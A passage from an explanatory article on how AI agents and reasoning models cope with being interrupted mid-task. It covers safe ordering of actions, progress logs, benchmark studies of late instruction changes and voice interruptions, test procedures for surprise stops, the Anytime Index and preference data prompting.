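So far the agent has been stopped while choosing what to do, but it can also be stopped partway through doing it. Suppose an agent is moving a hotel booking to another date, and someone stops it after it cancels the old booking but before it makes the new one. Each action was correct, but the customer has no room. A stored answer doesn't help, because the problem is in the hotel's records, not in the agent's memory.

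The best evidence on half-finished tasks comes from tests in which a user changes the instruction and lets the agent continue. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave agents 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. During each task, a new message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. By default, it came once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as in an earlier run without the message.

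In one task, the agent had to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It had already entered a starting point and requested the route when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a local attraction, instead. The web page still showed the old route, so acknowledging the change was not enough. In the unsuccessful run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the routes before answering.

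Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models from 2025 that were tested, completed 55% of the tasks within 30 actions after a requirement was added, and Mistral Large 3 completed 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. These figures don't measure how much the change itself lowered the completion rate, because the comparison runs received only the original, incomplete instruction. An agent that had known the full instruction from the start might also have failed many of the tasks.

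Zou and colleagues conclude that large models cope well with late changes and smaller ones do worse. Opus completed 47% of the tasks when the change came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%, a difference of only eight tasks. For some of the other models, the paper has identical rows of results under different names, so the conclusion needs confirmation.

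A voice agent has to remember how much it has already said. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) interrupted voice agents mid-sentence during procedures such as an application for housing assistance, with 428 interruptions across 45 synthetic conversations. When the user just says "mm-hm", the agent should finish its sentence. OpenAI's models did this correctly only 7% to 31% of the time. Otherwise they restarted the sentence, remarked on the "mm-hm" or said something new. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were correct 62% to 68% of the time, but its newer Gemini 3 models only 13% to 32%. The OpenAI and Gemini 3 models did much better when the user added a relevant detail or changed the subject, so their weakness seems specific to resuming exactly where they stopped. The difference was modest for the Gemini 2.5 models.

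### Safe intermediate states and recorded progress

The hotel agent can protect the customer by making the new booking before it cancels the old one. If someone stops it in between, she has two rooms, and either she or the agent can cancel one later. Changing the order takes no extra work, and the customer has a room at every moment. When no order is safe, the agent should at least wait to start the risky steps until it has everything it needs to finish them quickly.

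The agent also needs a record of its actions that survives the interruption. Before it pays an invoice, it can record that it is about to pay, and afterwards that the payment went through. If it later finds only the first entry, it should check with the bank before paying again. If every payment has a unique number and the bank ignores repeats, the agent can instead resend the payment with the same number.

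Such records matter because an agent's work is hard to undo. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting messages from an agent's transcript does not undo file changes or requests already sent. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead restores the agent's context and working environment together from a saved copy, while keeping information from earlier attempts. But restoring a saved copy cannot reverse a bank payment. According to *ACRFence* (2026), none of 12 major agent frameworks ensured that such an action would take effect exactly once.

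A more detailed record can also limit how much work the agent has to repeat. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method, REVISE, that redoes only the work invalidated by a changed instruction. In the map task, a new starting point invalidates both travel times but not the destination. The agent can know this only if it has recorded which results depend on which inputs.

Another safeguard is to hold back actions that affect the outside world until something has checked them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this reduced irreversible mistakes. It also makes some interruptions harmless. If an agent is stopped after preparing twenty emails and sending none, anyone can review the drafts. But if each email is useful by itself, holding back all twenty means that no emails have been sent if the agent is stopped just before the end. The agent should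 send each of those emails as soon as it is ready, and hold back as a group only actions that would do harm if carried out separately, such as a cancellation and the booking that replaces it.

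## Testing how well an agent withstands interruption

A test of how well an agent copes with interruption has to interrupt the agent. An ordinary benchmark scores an agent's answer only after the agent finishes. On such a benchmark, the courier's fixed computation beats her interruptible planner because only the fixed computation finds the 60-minute route.

### The test procedure

1. Choose a distribution of stopping times, as close as possible to the times at which people or events will really stop the agent.
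2. Start the agent on a task, draw a stopping time and keep it hidden from the agent.
3. Stop the agent at that time and take the answer it then gives. If it gives none within an agreed limit, score the default action instead.
4. Count all the computation between the stop and the answer.
5. Repeat this on many tasks, and several times on each task if the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

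At each stopping time, the tester should record the quality of the answers, the share of runs with no answer, the delay before the answer, and how often an answer is worse than an earlier one from the same run. Average quality alone doesn't distinguish an agent that always gives mediocre answers from one that gives perfect answers in some runs and none in others.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran a test of this kind on open language models. They used multiple-choice questions, 198 on graduate-level science from GPQA Diamond and 500 on many subjects from MMLU-Pro, and stopped the models without warning after fixed numbers of tokens. Their main method takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. This is quick and repeatable, but it always produces an answer, so it can't show how often a model would have failed to give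 one. They also had models write an answer in at most 16 tokens, and counted a missing or garbled letter as wrong.

The test needs a no-reasoning baseline to show how much the reasoning added. Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning, and 60.0%, 70.8% and 76.6% when stopped after 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Its first 512 tokens of reasoning therefore added 9.6 points. To check whether the gains depended on the trace's content, Carlon and colleagues replaced each trace with an equally long one from a different question. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 17.8 points, more than when they shuffled the trace's tokens or replaced them with random ones.

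Average accuracy curves can also hide cases where a model's answer goes from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly after 2,000 tokens and 65 after 4,000. It may have gained five, or it may have gained 15 and lost 10. In the second case, an agent that could tell which of its two answers was right would score 75. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to cut the same run at both points and compare the answers problem by problem. Carlon and colleagues use a measure called *stable correctness*, which counts an answer as correct only if the model still gives the correct answer at every later checkpoint.

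A tester can sometimes use one run to test many stopping times. With a language model, the tester can save one complete trace and cut copies of it at different points. With a route planner, the tester can log each new route and the time it appeared. A half-written route won't appear in the log, so the tester should also interrupt some runs, including while the planner is replacing its stored answer. But an agent that changes bookings or sends emails needs a new run and a fresh copy of its environment for every stop.

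Even if an agent gives an answer in all 100 interrupted runs, its true failure rate could be about 3%.

### Choosing the stopping times

The best source of stopping times is a log of real interruptions, but a simple count can mislead because it ignores how many runs were still under way. Suppose a company logs 1,000 runs. In the first ten seconds, 500 runs finish and users interrupt 100. In the next ten seconds, users interrupt 80 of the remaining 400. The number of interruptions fell, but the share of runs interrupted rose from 10% to 20%, so users were getting less patient. A slower agent would face many late interruptions that this log doesn't contain, because most of the logged runs had ended by then.

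Without a log, the tester can stop the agent at times that double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and publish the whole curve. For a schedule of contract runs, the test should include stops just before each run finishes. These stops are the worst case, which the acceleration ratio describes and random stops seldom hit.

With language models, the tester also has to choose whether to cut each reasoning trace at a fraction of its full length, as Wu and colleagues mostly did, or after a fixed number of tokens. Cutting at a fraction makes problems of different lengths comparable and shows whether a model tends to reach its answers early or late in its reasoning, but it doesn't show how many tokens the model had used before the cut.

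A cut at a fixed number of tokens is closer to a real interruption, but it mixes easy problems the model has finished with hard ones it has barely begun. This misleads a tester who looks only at unfinished runs. In the invented example below, 60 easy questions take 1,000 tokens each and 40 hard ones take 10,000.

| Share answered correctly | Stopped after 500 tokens | Stopped after 4,000 tokens |
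|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 90% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 30% |
| All questions | 38% | 66% |
| Questions still running | 38% | 30% |

The figure in the last row falls even though the model improved on both kinds of question, because only the hard ones are left. Keeping finished answers in the count and publishing the share of runs still going corrects this. On GPQA Diamond, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B runs and 9.1% of GPT-OSS-20B runs were still going after 8,192 tokens.

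Wu and colleagues combined both approaches by grouping their interrupted AIME runs first by the length of the problem's full trace, a rough measure of difficulty, and then by how much the model had written when it was stopped. For Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral, a hard stop had almost no effect on accuracy for the problems with the shortest traces, but clearly reduced it for the middle groups. On the problems with the longest traces, accuracy was already low without interruption, so it could not fall much further. A benchmark made up of very easy and very hard problems could therefore make a fragile model look robust.

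For most purposes, I would use fixed times for the main result and group the problems by length to explain it. Comparisons between models should use times in seconds, because models write at different speeds and divide text into tokens differently.

### Finishing early and answering better

A model may score higher at a given stop because it has finished, or because its unfinished reasoning leads to better answers. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting these two effects separately, along with overall accuracy at the stop and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

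One experiment tested an instruction telling Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and give priority to an early usable answer. The model attempted each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions eight times with and without it. At 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose much more, from 18.2% to 31.9%. Many of the extra finished answers must therefore have been to questions the model would have got right anyway if forced to answer. In pairs where neither run had finished, the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 points, so it did more than make the model stop sooner. At 2,048 tokens, the overall accuracy gain was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

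Announcing a token limit was less useful. A prompt that stated a limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the model, unlike a contract algorithm, mostly did not fit its work to the limit. On GPQA Diamond, raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

At 512 tokens, GPT-OSS was 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate on low and medium effort than on high effort, mainly because more of the lower-effort runs had finished. High effort could do better when it had time to finish. The lower settings were also more often confidently wrong. When they finished, they gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases, compared with at most 12% for high-effort runs stopped at the same length. Such a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is better than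 the default action.

### The Anytime Index

A full set of curves is hard to compare across many agents, so researchers often reduce each curve to a single number. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, propose the *Anytime Index*. Suppose one measures quality at budgets *b*₁ < … < *b*ₘ, and let *R*ⱼ be the best score at any budget up to *b*ⱼ. The index is

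∑ⱼ ½(*R*ⱼ + *R*ⱼ₊₁)(*b*ⱼ₊₁ − *b*ⱼ) / ((*b*ₘ − *b*₁) *Q*ₘₐₓ),

where the sum runs from *j* = 1 to *m* − 1 and *Q*ₘₐₓ is the best score that any of the compared methods could reach. The numerator is the area under the curve of best scores, with straight lines between the measured points. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If quality never falls and the stop is equally likely anywhere between the smallest and largest budgets, the index estimates the average quality at the stop as a share of *Q*ₘₐₓ.

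Suppose two agents are tested at 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, with 0.9 as the best score. A late finisher has quality 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.9, while a steady improver has 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. For the late finisher, only the last stretch has any area, 0.45. Dividing that by four stretches and by 0.9 gives an index of 0.125. For the steady improver, the four stretches contribute 0.4, 0.55, 0.625 and 0.675, which gives an index of 0.625. A benchmark that marked only the final answers would rank the late finisher first.

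The score of 0.125 is still too high if the late finisher is a fixed computation that needs exactly 1,000 tokens. The straight line from 0 to 0.9 gives it 0.45 at 900 tokens, when it has no answer. Counting only the answer at the latest budget reached gives the late finisher 0 and the steady improver 0.57. Straight lines are reasonable for an average over many problems with different finishing times, but not for a single jump at a known time. Testing every 100 tokens instead of every 200 would halve the excess.

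The scores also depend on which agents are compared. If a third agent raised the best score to 1, the other two would drop to 0.11 and 0.56 without any change in their behaviour. Thayer and Ruml's *Anytime Heuristic Search* measures quality relatively in the same way. Its table of areas omits two methods because they found no solution to many of the problems. A test of interruption should keep those failures in the table, since users would face them.

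Using the best score so far is a bigger problem because it hides any decline in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with budgets from 200 to 1,600 tokens. Its accuracy averaged 43.9% over all the budgets but was only 32.0% at the largest, while its index was 54.4 on a scale of 100. Division by *Q*ₘₐₓ probably doesn't explain the high index, since xAI's Grok-3 had an average accuracy of 11.1% and an index of 11.0 on the same problems, which suggests that *Q*ₘₐₓ was close to 100%. If so, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy must have reached at least 54.4% at some budget for its best score so far to average that much, and the index hides a drop of more than 22 points by the largest budget.

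A user who interrupts at 1,600 tokens receives the current answer. The earlier one is available only if the agent stored it and can recognise that it was better. If only the average score matters, a rough rule might be enough. For example, if earlier tests show that accuracy peaks at 700 tokens, the agent can write an answer there and return it at every later stop. But the models in this experiment wrote their answers only after they were interrupted, so they had no earlier answer to return. A fair summary should average the scores of the current answers, and give the index beside that average only for agents that keep their best answer.

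It is also unclear why accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute a milder decline in GPT-4o's trip plans to revisions that break an already valid plan and to small errors that build up. The decline on AIME might partly reflect the method. The paper doesn't specify how they score a trace that ends before a given budget. If they exclude such traces, the scores at larger budgets come from harder problems. The model may also do more reasoning in its answer after an early cut. In the trip-planning test, an answer could run to 4,096 tokens, while the largest thinking budget was 800. The index doesn't count any tokens written after the cut.

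### Preference data prompting

The same paper proposes *preference data prompting* to improve early answers without retraining. The prompt shows the model pairs of its own reasoning traces, each with one that led to a good answer and one that led to a bad one.

To build the pairs for trip planning, the model writes 64 traces for each of five example problems. A program cuts every trace at each budget from 100 to 800 tokens, prompts the model for a travel plan and scores the plan by the share of the user's requirements it meets. At each budget, the program selects the pair of traces with the largest difference in score. Because both traces in a pair are the same length, the contrast between them comes from how the model reasoned. The prompt includes all eight pairs but not the plans.

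Zhang and colleagues tested this on trip planning, AIME and GPQA with seven models. The table gives the Anytime Index averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Good traces only | Good and bad traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 85.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.7 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
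| GPT-4o | 38.7 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8 | 53.3 | 53.9 |

The full method beat the ordinary prompt for every model, and adding the bad traces helped every model except GPT-4o. The gains varied by benchmark, however. Across the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the index rose in 16, stayed the same in one and fell in four. GPT-OSS-120B's index, for example, rose from 45.9 to 78.3 on trip planning but fell from 54.4 to 52.9 on AIME.

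The method may help little when the interruption comes very early. On trip planning, Zhang and colleagues report that it roughly matched the ordinary prompt at the smallest token budgets and did better at larger ones, starting at 200 tokens for Grok-3. It also adds eight pairs of traces, from 100 to 800 tokens long, to the prompt. The model must process these 7,200 extra tokens before it starts, unless the server keeps them in memory. The method may still be worthwhile for a service that handles many similar requests, because the service has to build the pairs only once.

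### From symptom to repair

Poor answers after an early stop can have several causes, which a few extra tests help to tell apart. If the agent gives the missing answers when told the stopping time in advance, it is behaving like a contract algorithm. If a different model can write the answer at once from the unfinished trace, the reasoning was good enough and the original model failed to use it. Varying the limit on the answer's length helps to show whether the model is still reasoning after the stop.

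Some of the repairs in the table require training the model. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage and panic. The other repairs change the program around the model or planner.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No answer until the work is complete | Fixed computation | Get a quick first answer from a simpler method, then improve it |
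| Good answers at announced deadlines, none at surprise stops | Contract algorithm | Run it on a doubling schedule |
| Much worse answers just before certain times | A long contract run is still unfinished | Reuse earlier work, or finish the run before the likeliest stopping time |
| Long delay after the stop | Reasoning continues inside the answer | Save short answers at intervals and limit their length |
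| Quick but wrong answer from a nearly complete trace | Panic, or too little practice with unfinished traces | Return a saved answer, or train on truncated traces |
| Later answers worse than earlier ones | Harmful revisions, or a search that keeps only its latest result | Keep the best answer if the agent can score it, or save one at the budget that tests best |
| Contradictory or incomplete answer | The program was overwriting its stored answer | Finish the new answer elsewhere, then switch to it in one step |
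| Confident early answers that are often wrong | The model's confidence is unreliable | Check confidence against results from interrupted runs, and use the default action when it is too low |
| Sensible move for a situation that has passed | The agent planned from an old observation | Supply new observations during reasoning, and check the move before acting |
| Task left in a harmful state | Unsafe order of actions | Reorder the actions, or hold back those that must happen together |
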